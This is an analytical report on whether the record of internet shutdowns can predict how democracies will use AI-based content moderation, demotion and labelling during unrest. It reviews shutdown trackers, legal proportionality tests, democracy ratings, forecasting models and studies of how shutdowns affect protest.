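# Predicting state use of AI content controls from the record of internet shutdowns

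## The forecasting question and the controls it covers

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access, or of a major communication service, that an authority orders or causes for a place or a population. Governments, including elected ones, have imposed shutdowns during protests, elections and wars. Access Now, a digital rights group, has tracked shutdowns since 2016. Its annual count for 2025, *When repression meets resistance*, lists 313 shutdowns in 52 countries.

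Governments also order platforms such as Facebook, TikTok or X to remove particular posts, and some have begun to require platforms to use software to find, label or hold back content. An AI content control is any use of machine learning to find, remove, demote or label content, whether by a state or by a platform under state requirement or pressure. The forecasting question is how democracies will use such controls during unrest, and how far the record of shutdowns can help to answer it. Shutdowns have been counted for a decade, while there is very little data on most AI content controls, so it is tempting to predict the use of these controls from the shutdown record.

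### The controls, from bluntest to finest

In a full shutdown, a ministry or police authority tells telecom operators to cut all access, and the operators switch off equipment or withdraw the routes by which traffic reaches their networks. Some authorities bypass the operators. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022) describes how the Syrian authorities, early in the Arab Spring, often cut power to districts where people planned to protest. A mobile-only shutdown cuts phone data but leaves voice calls and fixed broadband working, which is enough to stop most people from sharing pictures in a country where they go online by phone. A local shutdown does the same for one town or district. Throttling slows a connection until it is nearly useless. A platform block makes one service unreachable while the rest of the internet works.

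Trackers disagree about which of these to count. Access Now includes throttling and blocks on social media or messaging services, but Björksten classes a block on Wikipedia or a newspaper as censorship, because people use those sites mainly to read rather than to talk to each other. The Oxford Internet Institute sorts shutdowns into blackouts, network shutdowns, platform blockages and slowdowns. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* is narrower, counting only disruptions that are artificial, remove internet access and affect a significant group of people. Marchant and Stremlau (2020) observe that advocacy organisations tend to draw a stark line between what is and isn't a shutdown. Such a line suits a campaign, but a forecast about governments moving from one control to another needs to cover the whole range.

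The finer controls target content rather than the connection. In a takedown order, a public authority demands that a platform remove or restrict particular posts or accounts. Automated moderation is software that scores content against a rule and, when the score crosses a threshold, acts on the content or passes it to a person. A state can require such software outright, or push platforms towards it by setting removal deadlines too short for human reviewers or by threatening their safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post. An authority may also press a platform to change its recommendation system so that certain material reaches fewer people. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) cites a list of four ways to do this: hiding a post from everyone except its author, removing it from search results, removing it from search suggestions, or lowering its rank.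 Synthetic-media detection estimates whether AI made or altered an image, recording, video or text, and the platform then labels the item or takes it down.

The times in the table are rough, and a government that has prepared in advance can beat them.

| Control | Who acts | Time to take effect | What affected people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Ministry or police order it; telecom operators carry it out | Minutes to hours | Everyone notices at once |
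| Mobile-only or local shutdown | The same, for chosen networks or districts | Minutes to hours | Residents notice; people elsewhere may not |
| Throttling | Telecom operators, on instruction | Minutes to hours | A slow connection, easy to blame on congestion |
| Platform block | Ministry, regulator or court orders it; operators filter traffic | Hours to days | Users of that service notice |
| Takedown order | Public authority demands it; platform removes or restricts | Hours to days for each order | The author may get a notice; readers seldom do |
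| Required automated moderation | Legislature or regulator sets the duty; platform runs the software | Months to build, then seconds per post | The author sometimes; readers seldom |
| Instructions about recommendation systems | Authority presses; platform alters the ranking | Days to arrange, then immediate | Almost nobody notices |
| Labelling or detection of synthetic media | Legislature or regulator sets the duty; platform or AI developer applies it | Months to build, then seconds per item | Readers see a label; they do not see a removal |

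Visibility falls unevenly from the top of the table to the bottom. Zhang and Sastry separate "hard" chokepoints, where the censor acts openly and information is permanently lost, from "soft" ones such as slowed traffic and manipulated rankings. They rate soft controls as cheaper and harder to detect, and expect milder public reactions to them. That expectation is reasonable, but they base it on how the techniques work, not on measurements of public anger. Their example of a hard control is a Brazilian court's block of X, after which more than 2.5 million users moved to the rival service Bluesky within days. They also count platform removals as hard controls, though they acknowledge that some users never learn that anything is missing.

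A difference at least as important for counting is that a shutdown is an event, with an order, a start and usually an end, while required automated moderation is a standing arrangement. Once it exists, officials may not need a new order when a riot breaks out, because a platform can lower the threshold at which its software removes posts, and trackers would then have no date to record.

### Forecasting from a reference class

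Reference-class forecasting predicts a new case from the frequencies in a set of similar past cases. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the usual example, which comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and the members' written guesses of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own optimistic guess. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

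Flyvbjerg divides the method into three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new case in that distribution. Here the class might be episodes of serious unrest in democracies, and the outcome would be whether and how the government restricted communication. A list of shutdowns includes only the episodes in which a government acted, so estimating how often governments do this also requires counting the protests during which the network stayed on.

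The hard part is choosing the reference class, because the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, as Hajek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Suppose a ministry orders platforms to label AI-made videos during a riot. The order is a response to unrest, a piece of platform regulation and a disclosure rule for consumers, and governments take these kinds of action at very different rates.

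Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder when the forecast concerns a new and unfamiliar technology. Shutdown frequencies may be too low a guide to the use of AI content controls, because a blackout stops card payments for the government's own supporters, which gives ministers a reason to hold back that they don't have with a quiet change in ranking. But the frequencies may also be too high, since telecom operators depend on state licences and generally obey, while a foreign platform can refuse, delay or go to court. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advises choosing more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree. Takedown orders are the obvious additional class, because they involve the same platforms as the AI tools.

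### Carry-over, substitution and addition

The carry-over hypothesis is that the kinds of events that triggered internet shutdowns will also trigger AI content controls, and that the checks on these controls will be just as weak. If it is right, new demands for filtering should cluster around protests, elections and communal violence in countries that already cut networks. Governments would publish little explanation for these demands, and courts would rule on them long after the event. Demands that are spread evenly through the year, or that mostly concern fraud and child abuse, would count against the hypothesis.

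Substitution is the hypothesis that governments will use AI content controls in place of shutdowns because the controls are narrower and cheaper. If it is correct, shutdowns should become rarer where content controls grow. The comparison must be between periods of similarly severe unrest, because calm years also bring fewer shutdowns. Björksten suggested in 2022 that governments under international pressure might turn to targeted shutdowns, throttling, app blocking and other less obvious disruptions to escape accountability. This was a conjecture about motives, and Access Now's worldwide shutdown totals have kept rising since.

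The addition hypothesis is that governments will use AI content controls alongside shutdowns and takedown orders, not in their place. If it is correct, governments should respond to a single episode of unrest with a shutdown, takedown orders and a demand for filtering or labelling, and the number of shutdowns should hold steady or increase as the newer controls spread.

Substitution and addition are competing explanations, at least within one country. Carry-over is compatible with either, because it concerns when governments use controls and what restrains them, not whether the older tools fall out of use. All three are harder to test because the finer controls are hard to see. If a government replaced its shutdowns with hidden demotion of posts, the public record would contain fewer shutdowns and no new controls, which would look like an improvement in freedom.

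### The proportionality test

The "weak checks" in the carry-over hypothesis are largely legal, and many courts judge restrictions on rights by a proportionality test. The majority of the UK Supreme Court set out a four-step version in a 2013 case about British sanctions on an Iranian bank, and UK Human Rights Blog (2013) reproduces the passage. The steps can be applied to a hypothetical case in which a ministry cuts all internet access for one day in a city of a million people after a killing, while rumours on a messaging app are drawing crowds to one neighbourhood.

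The judges first consider whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. Preventing more deaths is important enough, but keeping footage of police violence off the internet is not, so their decision depends heavily on whether they believe the ministry's account of its purpose.

They then ask whether the measure has a rational connection to that objective. Crowds may find it harder to gather without the app. But residents also can't use it to check the rumour or receive a warning to stay indoors, and Björksten points out that a shutdown can fail to prevent violence while cutting people off from emergency services. Courts usually require little at this step, and the ministry would probably satisfy them.

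The next step is to ask whether the ministry could have used a less intrusive measure, such as blocking the one app, ordering the removal of particular posts, or cutting access in the neighbourhood for three hours. AI content controls matter most at this step. A ministry with a filter that can find the rumour will struggle to defend a blackout, though it may point out that classifiers make mistakes. The filter also looks moderate in this comparison, as almost any measure would next to a citywide shutdown.

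Last, the judges weigh the severity of the consequences and look for a fair balance between individual rights and the community's interests. A shutdown that passed the earlier steps could still fail this one, because nearly all of the million residents took no part in the violence but lost a day of trade and of contact with their families.

The test can allow a shutdown. India's Supreme Court held that the government could impose even a complete shutdown if it was temporary, necessary and proportionate, according to Global Freedom of Expression's case summary, *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020).

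### Which countries count as democracies

Two widely used indices distinguish democracies from autocracies differently. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, surveys scholars and country experts (Pew Research Center, 2026) and sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections for the executive and satisfactory levels of suffrage, free expression and free association. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies of both kinds, with a possible range of 74 to 95 after allowing for measurement error.

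Analysts for the American organisation Freedom House score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, and review meetings then settle the scores. Freedom House (2026) calls a country an electoral democracy if it gets at least 7 of 12 points for its electoral process, 20 of 40 for political rights overall and 30 of 60 for civil liberties. Democracy Without Borders reports a tally of 106 electoral democracies. *Freedom in the World 2026* gives Freedom House's stricter label, "Free", to 88 countries.

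India's classification matters most. Nord and colleagues class the country as an electoral autocracy and do not give it the mark they use for countries close to the boundary. Freedom House rates it Partly Free, with 11 points for electoral process, 31 for political rights and 31 for civil liberties, so it qualifies as an electoral democracy by a single point. Those scores exclude Indian Kashmir, which Freedom House assesses separately and where the shutdown in the Supreme Court case took place. The V-Dem label has drawn objections in India, where the magazine Open's *Assembly Elections 2026* calls it a mischaracterisation. Access Now attributes 65 of the 313 shutdowns of 2025 to Indian authorities, so this disputed classification determines whether about a fifth of the year's recorded shutdowns count as imposed by democracies.

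Using these ratings to select democracies can also be circular. Both indices take freedom of expression into account, and Freedom House mentions internet disruptions when it explains India's score for freedom of assembly. A government that cuts networks often enough can lose its rating as a democracy partly for that reason, and a researcher who then looked only at the remaining democracies would find them restrained in their use of shutdowns. Ratings can also change quickly. The V-Dem Institute reports that the United States fell from 20th to 51st place on its liberal democracy index within one year, although it remains an electoral democracy, as do the United Kingdom and Nepal. France is still rated a liberal democracy but is close to the lower boundary.

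This report therefore counts a country as a democracy if it met Freedom House's three thresholds in the last edition before the event. This definition includes India, which is right for a question about elected governments, but India alone can then make up a large share of any total. If a pattern disappears when India is left out, it is specific to India and would be a poor basis for predicting what France or the United Kingdom will do.

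## Counts of shutdowns and the statistical models built on them

### Access Now's totals

Myanmar and India accounted for just over half of the 313 shutdowns in 2025. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, by Rosson and Anthonio, lists 95 in Myanmar and 65 in India. Pakistan had 20 and Russia 19, while 23 of the 52 countries with shutdowns had one each. India's figure was its lowest since 2017, though authorities cut access in Delhi during protests in 2026.

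The list records shutdowns by the country where people lost access, which is not always the country whose government cut it off. In Myanmar, the military junta imposed 76 of the 95 shutdowns. Eight other parties, including resistance forces and the Thai and Chinese authorities, imposed the remaining 19. Worldwide, 18 shutdowns came from across a border. Access Now includes among these Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's energy infrastructure that disrupted the internet in several regions.

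Armed conflict accounts for 125 of the year's 313 shutdowns, or 40 percent. Protests and political instability account for 64, elections for 12 and school exams for 11. Six of the election shutdowns are also counted under protests. Access Now categorizes shutdowns by their circumstances, which may differ from the reason officials gave. For a forecast about unrest in democracies, the 64 protest shutdowns are a closer reference class than all 313, but they still include shutdowns in Iran, Myanmar and Tanzania.

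The yearly totals also change after publication, because Access Now's researchers keep learning of earlier shutdowns and add them to the year in which they happened. Access Now first published 283 shutdowns for 2023 and 296 for 2024, and now gives 289 and 304. Those revisions of six and eight are nearly as large as the rise of nine from 2024 to 2025 (304 to 313). Comparing first-published figures (283, 296, 313) is fairer than comparing a new count with a revised one. Some of the long-run growth may also reflect better detection, since the coalition that supplies Access Now with reports has grown from about 70 member organisations in 2016 to more than 366 today.

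Platform blocks have grown faster than shutdowns overall. Rosson and Anthonio count 58 blocks in 2023, 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025, an increase of 36, while all shutdowns rose by 24. Subtracting the blocks leaves 231 shutdowns in 2023 and 219 in 2025. The subtraction is rough because a single entry can combine a block with a wider cut, but it suggests that recent growth in the count comes from blocks on services such as Facebook, WhatsApp and TikTok.

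Seven countries first appeared in the record in 2025. They include Albania, Lithuania, Panama and the United States, which are electoral democracies by Freedom House's thresholds, and Papua New Guinea, which also holds contested elections.

| Country | What Access Now counted | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | One-year ban on TikTok | A teenager had killed another, and the government blamed the platform for violence among children |
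| Angola | Internet cut for at least three hours | Planned protests over fuel prices |
| Cambodia | Cut in service arriving from Thai providers | Border tensions with Thailand |
| Lithuania | Block on VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, two Russian social networks | EU sanctions against Russia |
| Panama | Internet and mobile phones cut in one province for nearly two weeks | Protests over pension reform, under a state of emergency |
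| Papua New Guinea | Two-day block on Facebook | Officials cited misinformation and pornography; the prime minister was due in court |
| United States | 14-hour suspension of TikTok and its owner's other apps | A national security law that the Supreme Court had upheld |

Among these elected governments, only Panama's cut people's connections in response to unrest. Lithuania acted against particular foreign companies under sanctions, and the United States did so under a statute. The new entries therefore provide only one clear case of shutdowns during protests spreading to democracies. The other entries are better evidence that democracies will restrict a named platform through ordinary law, which is also how they are likely to require content to be filtered or labeled.

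### The Internet Society's series

The Internet Society has kept its own record of shutdowns, called Pulse, since 2019. *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), by the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, audits that record, covering 61 countries. India had the most recorded shutdowns from 2019 to 2025, more than twice as many as Iraq, which came second. South Asia accounted for 48.8 percent of all events.

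The two trackers differ most over exams. Pulse has 59 exam-related shutdowns in 2025 and Access Now has 11, because Access Now makes one entry for each exam period, however many times the authorities cut the network during it. Its six entries for Iraq cover 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 limited to the Kurdistan region. Access Now's rule roughly counts government decisions, while Pulse's comes closer to counting interruptions. Both rules are valid, but a forecaster would conclude that the leading specific cause of shutdowns is now school exams if using Pulse's frequencies, or war if using Access Now's.

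The trend for protests is even harder to establish. Pulse attributes 49 shutdowns to protests in 2019 and 23 in 2024. Its largest category, with 389 cases, is "government action", which covers shutdowns that the authorities ordered but nobody could attribute to a more specific motive. That category shrank from 119 cases in 2019 to 22 in 2025. Some of the unexplained orders of 2019 may well have been responses to protests, in which case protest shutdowns fell more steeply than Pulse's counts show.

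The trackers also differ on which countries have had shutdowns. Pulse includes blocks on major services but lists no shutdowns in North America, while Access Now counts the 14-hour suspension of TikTok in the United States.

Pulse records start and end times, which makes it possible to measure how long shutdowns last. Of all its events, 70.8 percent lasted a day or less and 95.4 percent ended within 30 days. National shutdowns were especially short, and the longest ended after 102 days. Many service blocks are also brief, but those still in force at the time of the audit had a median duration of more than 900 days. According to the audit, the longest shutdown in a democracy was in Jammu and Kashmir, at more than 550 days. These durations are relevant to AI content controls because service blocks, which are finer restrictions than shutdowns, are the ones that tend to become permanent.

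### How trackers verify an event

A shutdown tracker has to establish that internet access failed and that somebody intended it to. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how Access Now does this. Its staff gather reports from local partners, news outlets, network-measurement groups, governments and companies, and from anonymous volunteers inside governments and companies. They add an event once they have high confidence that it was deliberate. When Bischof and colleagues checked the entries against network measurements, they found some mistaken start dates, usually because someone had entered the publication date of a news article.

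The Internet Society now sorts shutdowns into three levels: those a government or provider has acknowledged, those that reputable measurements confirm, and those that local people have reported but nobody can confirm technically. Unconfirmed reports are common for single neighbourhoods, thinly populated regions, mobile networks and targeted throttling. They are also more common for older events, partly because some measurement archives have disappeared. A rise over time in confirmed shutdowns may therefore reflect better records.

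An outage in Cameroon in October 2025 shows how hard it is to establish intent. Internet access failed for about 17 hours during vote counting and protests, and operators blamed a fault where an undersea cable comes ashore. Rosson and Anthonio infer from the quick recovery that somebody tampered with the cable. They count the outage as two shutdowns, one in Cameroon and one in the Central African Republic, which gets part of its connection through Cameroon. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre cite the same outage as an example of how hard it is to tell a technical failure from an ordered shutdown. The inference from quick recovery is weak because unplanned outages in the data of Bischof and colleagues were shorter than shutdowns, with a median of two hours against five and a half.

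### What a single entry leaves out

Access Now has one entry each for Togo and the United States in 2025. The US entry is for the 14 hours without TikTok. The Togo entry is for restrictions during protests, when the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram, YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo, some of them for three months, and slowed all internet access from nine in the morning to midnight for more than nine weeks.

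The population and area affected vary just as widely. Four shutdowns in Afghanistan cut off more than 43 million people, while many of Myanmar's 95 affected a township or a group of villages. Annual totals also include shutdowns that began in earlier years and remain in force. The 2025 figures include Venezuelan blocks that began in August 2024 and a shutdown on the island of Annobón, in Equatorial Guinea, that began in July 2024. The 2025 total of 313 is therefore higher than the number of times governments decided that year to restrict access, which is the figure a forecaster would most like to have.

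Many shutdown orders never become public. Outside India, where the law requires publication, authorities acknowledged only 33 percent of protest-related shutdowns in 2025. Trackers could record the rest because users noticed them and network traffic dropped.

### Models of when shutdowns happen

Bischof and colleagues combined Access Now's record with measurements from IODA, a project that monitors a country's connectivity by tracking how many of its address blocks other networks can reach, how many respond to test messages, and how much stray traffic leaves the country. Their data cover 155 countries from January 2018 to August 2021 and contain 219 national shutdowns in 35 countries. They also include 714 outages that no government ordered, which serve as a comparison group because poor and authoritarian countries have more of both shutdowns and unordered outages.

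They then calculated how often a shutdown took place on the same day as an election, a protest or a coup.

| Event | Shutdown on such a day | Shutdown on other days | Unplanned outage on such a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Protest | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Coup | 28.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The daily probability is about 16 times higher at elections, 9 times higher at protests and nearly 300 times higher at coups. The results held when the researchers compared days within the same country and when they used weeks instead of days. The researchers measured associations but did not test how well these events forecast later shutdowns.

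The multipliers are also less exact than they look. The data contain only seven coups, and the 28.6 percent figure represents two of them. The baseline of 0.1 percent is rounded and could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 percent, so the election multiplier could be anywhere from about 10 to 33. The protest data cover 2018 and 2019 and come from a database of mass mobilisation in autocracies, so the factor of 9 is a finding about autocracies.

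The gap is even wider for democracies. Bischof and colleagues left out subnational shutdowns, and 85 percent of the subnational blackouts in Access Now's record took place in India. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, no country scored above 0.481 in a year when it had a national shutdown. The 1.6 percent risk for election days is an average across established democracies, where the study found no cases, and countries where the risk is far higher.

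In *Communications Breakdowns*, a master's thesis, Lavelle (2020) used Access Now's data for 2016 and 2017 to test whether protests in one year go with more shutdowns in the next. Lavelle used negative binomial regression, which suits counts with many zeros, and divided countries by their score on the same V-Dem index into autocracies (up to 0.2), hybrid regimes (up to 0.68) and democracies. More demonstrations went with more shutdowns in hybrid regimes, though the statistical support was weak. Neither violent protest nor the share of people online had a clear effect once Lavelle separated the regime types.

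The argument behind this result is plausible: hybrid regimes leave enough room for protest to threaten the government, and their courts and legislatures are too weak to restrain it. But the result rests on only two years of data. The democratic group contained no shutdowns, so the model could not produce a usable estimate for it. India had many shutdowns in those years, so it must have been outside that group, and it may account for much of the hybrid result.

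*Modeling Digital Repression* (Forner, 2026) uses data on 566 shutdowns from 1995 to 2011 and ratings of political regimes from the Polity 5 project. A decision tree estimates how severe a shutdown was, and a logistic classifier identifies the type of regime from the features of the shutdown, with a reported accuracy of more than 93 percent. The models cannot estimate whether a shutdown will happen, because the data include no days or countries without one. The classifier's accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If nine-tenths of the shutdowns came from autocracies, labeling every regime an autocracy would be right 90 percent of the time. Forner did not design the models for real-time prediction, and the data end before most people had smartphones.

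### Risk scores

The Internet Society (2025) publishes a shutdown risk for each country as part of a tool that estimates economic losses. It calculates the risk by fitting a linear equation to monthly data. The outcome is 1 if a country had a shutdown that month and 0 if it did not. The predictors are the kind of conflict (battles, protests, riots and so on), whether the country held a parliamentary election, and whether it had a shutdown in the previous 12 months. A linear equation can produce probabilities below 0 or above 100 percent, and the tool resets these to 0 and 100. The tool's documentation gives no measure of how well the equation fits the data.

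The Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Provides Clues for Verifying Internet Shutdown Risk* gives scores from 2024 of 100 percent for Myanmar, 16.28 percent for India and 8.22 percent for Iraq. The documentation defines the score as the likelihood of a shutdown in a particular year, but Iraq had already had 22 shutdowns that year, so its likelihood was plainly close to certainty. The scores are therefore hard to use as probabilities, though they may help to rank countries. Panama's score was close to zero, and in June 2025 its government cut off internet access in a province. One surprise does not refute a low probability, but it does illustrate how any model that relies heavily on past shutdowns will give a low score to almost every country about to impose its first.

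A country's neighbours may help predict these first cases. For countries with no earlier shutdown in Pulse, Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre calculated the chance of recording one in a given year. The chance was 9.5 percent if a bordering country had a shutdown in the previous year and about 1 percent if none did. They suggest that governments may copy each other, but note that neighbours also share crises and policies. Lithuania is an example of shared policy. It blocked the two Russian networks under EU sanctions, three years after neighbouring Latvia had blocked them. The analysis counts only shutdowns since 2019, so it can treat a government with older shutdowns as if it had none.

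### A worked base rate

A large multiplier still gives a low probability when the starting probability is tiny. For example, if a democracy has a daily shutdown probability of 1 in 10,000, or one shutdown in about 27 years, multiplying by 16 for an election day gives 0.16 percent. A forecaster who predicted a shutdown at every such election would be right about once in 625 elections. The average in Bischof and colleagues' data is ten times higher than this assumed rate, mostly because of a few countries that shut down the internet often. Myanmar, Syria and Iraq account for 143 of the 182 shutdowns that IODA measured.

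Suppose another country started a shutdown on 18 days of the past year, a daily rate of about 5 percent. Here the multiplier has to apply to the odds, since multiplying a probability of 10 percent by 16 would give an impossible 160 percent. Odds of 5 to 95 are 0.053. Sixteen times that is 0.84, which is a probability of 0.84 divided by 1.84, or 46 percent. The election and the multiplier are the same as before, so the forecast is 46 percent instead of 1 in 625 only because this country has started shutdowns more often. The calculation assumes that elections raise the odds equally in both countries, which nobody has shown.

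Forecasting over a longer period also helps. A daily probability of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 3.6 percent over a year and 17 percent over five. Across 30 such democracies, a forecaster should expect roughly one shutdown a year but could not name the country or the date.

### Which country and which day

The best evidence on timing is Voidly's *Shutdown onset is not predictable 7 days out* (2026), in which the company audited its own forecasts. Its seven-day forecast had scored about 0.95 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is no better than chance). The score was high because censorship tends to persist, so a forecast that next week will resemble this week is usually right. On the days when a shutdown was about to begin, the forecast scored about 0.33.

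Voidly then modelled only new shutdowns, using two years of data from 40 countries and excluding every day on which a shutdown was already in force. That left 21,462 country-days, 297 of which were followed by a new shutdown within a week. The inputs included nearby elections, measures of unrest, recent censorship and events in other countries. Voidly fitted three kinds of model to the earlier period and tested them on the later one, and all three scored between 0.45 and 0.49. One shutdown can account for up to seven of the 297 days, so there were probably far fewer than 297 separate shutdowns. The result is still credible, in part because the company had a commercial interest in finding the opposite.

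Voidly (2026) reported in October on a newer model that uses Access Now's record. The model scored 0.917 on later data when comparing countries with one another, but its median score across 13 countries was 0.440 when comparing days within a single country. The data mark 972 of 1,750 days as positive for India and 7 for the United States, so a model can score very well across countries by learning only that difference.

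These results are compatible with the multipliers for elections and protests because the two studies covered different time frames. Bischof and colleagues looked at shutdowns on the day of the event, whereas Voidly tried to predict them up to a week ahead, when most protests have not yet started. Election dates are public long in advance, but elections accounted for only 12 of the 313 shutdowns of 2025, so even a strong election effect can explain few of them.

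### Predictors that could carry over to AI controls

A government's own history is the best candidate for a predictor because it reflects whether ministers are willing to restrict communication, whether officials have the legal powers, and whether courts have stopped them before, none of which depends on the technology. In *Digital Darkness*, Çalışkan compared 42 countries between 2018 and 2024 and found that those with frequent shutdowns were 68 percent more likely to introduce permanent digital controls. This fits the carry-over hypothesis, but it would also be true if the same authoritarian governments used more of every kind of control. Most democracies have had few shutdowns or none, so their record of takedown orders and platform regulation is probably more relevant.

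Elections and protests should also predict controls that need a fresh order, such as an urgent demand to remove posts. They should be much poorer predictors of required automated moderation or labelling, which are standing arrangements. The influence of neighbours could be stronger for AI controls than for shutdowns, at least in Europe, where one EU law can bind 27 countries at once. Regime type may be a much weaker predictor of AI controls than of shutdowns, because established democracies have laws on platforms but almost no national shutdowns.

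State ownership of networks is unlikely to help predict AI content controls. Bischof and colleagues found more shutdowns where state-owned operators controlled a large share of a country's internet addresses, since a government can order its own company to disconnect people. Facebook and TikTok are not state-owned in the countries that regulate them. A government's leverage over a platform might replace ownership as a predictor. That leverage depends on the size of the market, whether the platform has staff in the country, and whether it can lose its safe harbour there.

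AI content controls have no counterpart to the technical signs of a shutdown. In the IODA data, 87 percent of shutdowns began on the hour or half hour, compared with 40 percent of unplanned outages, and nearly all the shutdowns showed up in all three signals. When a platform removes or demotes a post, the connection keeps working and none of these signals changes. Researchers would have to depend on published orders, court files and whatever the platforms disclose, which would be like counting only acknowledged shutdowns. Governments that publish their orders would then look like the heaviest users of AI controls. Forecasters can reduce this bias by counting laws and formal requirements over a year or more, since these are public in most democracies even when their daily effects are not.

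## Studies of whether selective controls replace shutdowns

The substitution hypothesis assumes that governments would stop cutting the internet if a narrower control worked as well and had fewer drawbacks for them. This is plausible only if shutdowns have serious drawbacks for the people who order them, or if they often fail to stop protests.

### What a shutdown costs

Most published figures for the cost of shutdowns come from formulas. *Disconnectors and the Disconnected* (Fiedler, 2024), a master's thesis on sub-Saharan Africa, reviews several of them. West put the cost of 81 disruptions in 19 countries at US$2.4 billion in 2016. Deloitte's estimate in the same year ranged from $0.6 million to $23.6 million a day for every 10 million inhabitants, depending on how many were online. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) still found a lack of rigorous economic analysis that researchers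 could apply to particular regions.

Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2025), in *Free Discontinuity Regression*, measured the effect of a single shutdown. On 26 September 2021, authorities in the Indian state of Rajasthan cut mobile internet from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. to prevent cheating in an exam for teachers. The cut affected an estimated 25 million people. Fewer than 4 percent of India's internet subscribers had a wired connection, so for most people the cut was close to a full shutdown.

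Some districts had announced the cut and others had not, so no reliable map of it existed. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke reconstructed one from the locations that 3.8 million phones had sent to apps on four Sundays. They split the region into squares five kilometres wide and, for each square, divided the number of location signals on the day of the shutdown by the average for the three previous Sundays. They then fitted a surface to these ratios that could vary smoothly but could also jump, and estimated the location and size of the jumps. The jumps followed the state border, except around a pocket in the northwest that had stayed online.

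The economic estimate uses phone location signals from within 150 metres of about 108,000 shops and other commercial or industrial sites. Some signals from inside the blackout were still available because phones get their position by satellite, and certain apps store these positions and send them later. Activity near the sites fell by about 35 percent at the eastern edge of the shutdown. Multiplying this by 0.7, the most cautious published figure for how closely phone movement tracks economic output, gives an economic loss of about 25 percent. Older formulas had predicted about 16 percent.

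However, phone signals near a shop do not measure sales, and only about a quarter of the usual signals got through. The phones that sent them may not have belonged to typical customers. The exam could also have changed people's movements in Rajasthan even with the network on, because hundreds of thousands of candidates took it there and not across the border. The pocket in the northwest partly answers this objection, because it lies inside the state, where the exam presumably took place too, and economic activity also changed abruptly at its edge.

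Officials accepted the loss of a quarter of a day's business to stop cheating in an exam, even though a loss that large is a strong reason to prefer a narrower tool. They probably accepted it because it fell on shopkeepers and their customers, not on the officials themselves. A large economic loss restrains a government only if somebody can hold it accountable.

### What shutdowns do to protest

According to *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020), most leaked and published shutdown orders express an expectation that cutting communication will weaken protest. The best-known counterargument concerns Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak's government cut the internet and mobile phone service early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protest. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, Hassanpour (2017) argues that the cut spread the unrest.

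The argument rests on a model that Slee (2011) describes in comments on an early version of the research. In this model, each person joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined, and a few people will go out regardless of what others do. Most people are cautious, so staying in touch with a large circle online can keep a person at home. Without phones or internet, Egyptians had to go outside to learn what was happening, and there they met people who were already protesting. According to Fiedler's summary of Hassanpour's evidence, protests in Cairo multiplied during the shutdown and spread through the city until they overwhelmed the security forces.

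But the protests of 28 January might well have spread even if the phones had worked. MERIP's *Revolution and Counter Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011) reports that organisers had circulated instructions for that day's protests beforehand. It was also a Friday, when noon prayers bring people to mosques all over the city.

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) used statistical models to compare shutdowns and protest across Indian states. Shutdowns were associated with increases in violent action far more than with increases in peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that peaceful protest depends more on communication and coordination than rioting does, so people who lose network access turn to tactics that need less of both. The study's main weakness is that officials cut networks when they expect violence, and some of the riots would have happened anyway. Fiedler adds that the data cover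 a single year in a country with an extreme number of shutdowns.

Rydzak and colleagues plotted daily counts of protests and riots in Africa before, during and after shutdowns between 2017 and mid-2019. Protests often continued as before or escalated. In Sudan, an association of 17 professional unions kept protests going through a social media block of more than two months. The plots are descriptive and cover only shutdowns imposed after protests had begun, so they cannot show what would have happened without the shutdowns.

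Fiedler tested a larger set, 58 nationwide shutdowns in 25 sub-Saharan countries from 2016 to 2022, using regression models of daily protest counts in each country. Protests increased early in shutdowns, dipped, and then increased again. Throttling and blocks on particular services were also associated with more protest, which suggests that milder restrictions may not provoke less anger. As in India, though, governments may have acted when they saw protests growing.

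In *Pulling the rug out from under the feet*, Schwarz and Paula examined protests in Africa from 2016 to 2023 and found that full shutdowns had little effect on ongoing protests but were associated with fewer protests starting in new places. They attribute this difference to established protests having organisers who know each other, while new ones still have to find them. The results come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes. They are compatible with Hassanpour's, since a crowd can scatter across one city while people in the next city hear nothing about it.

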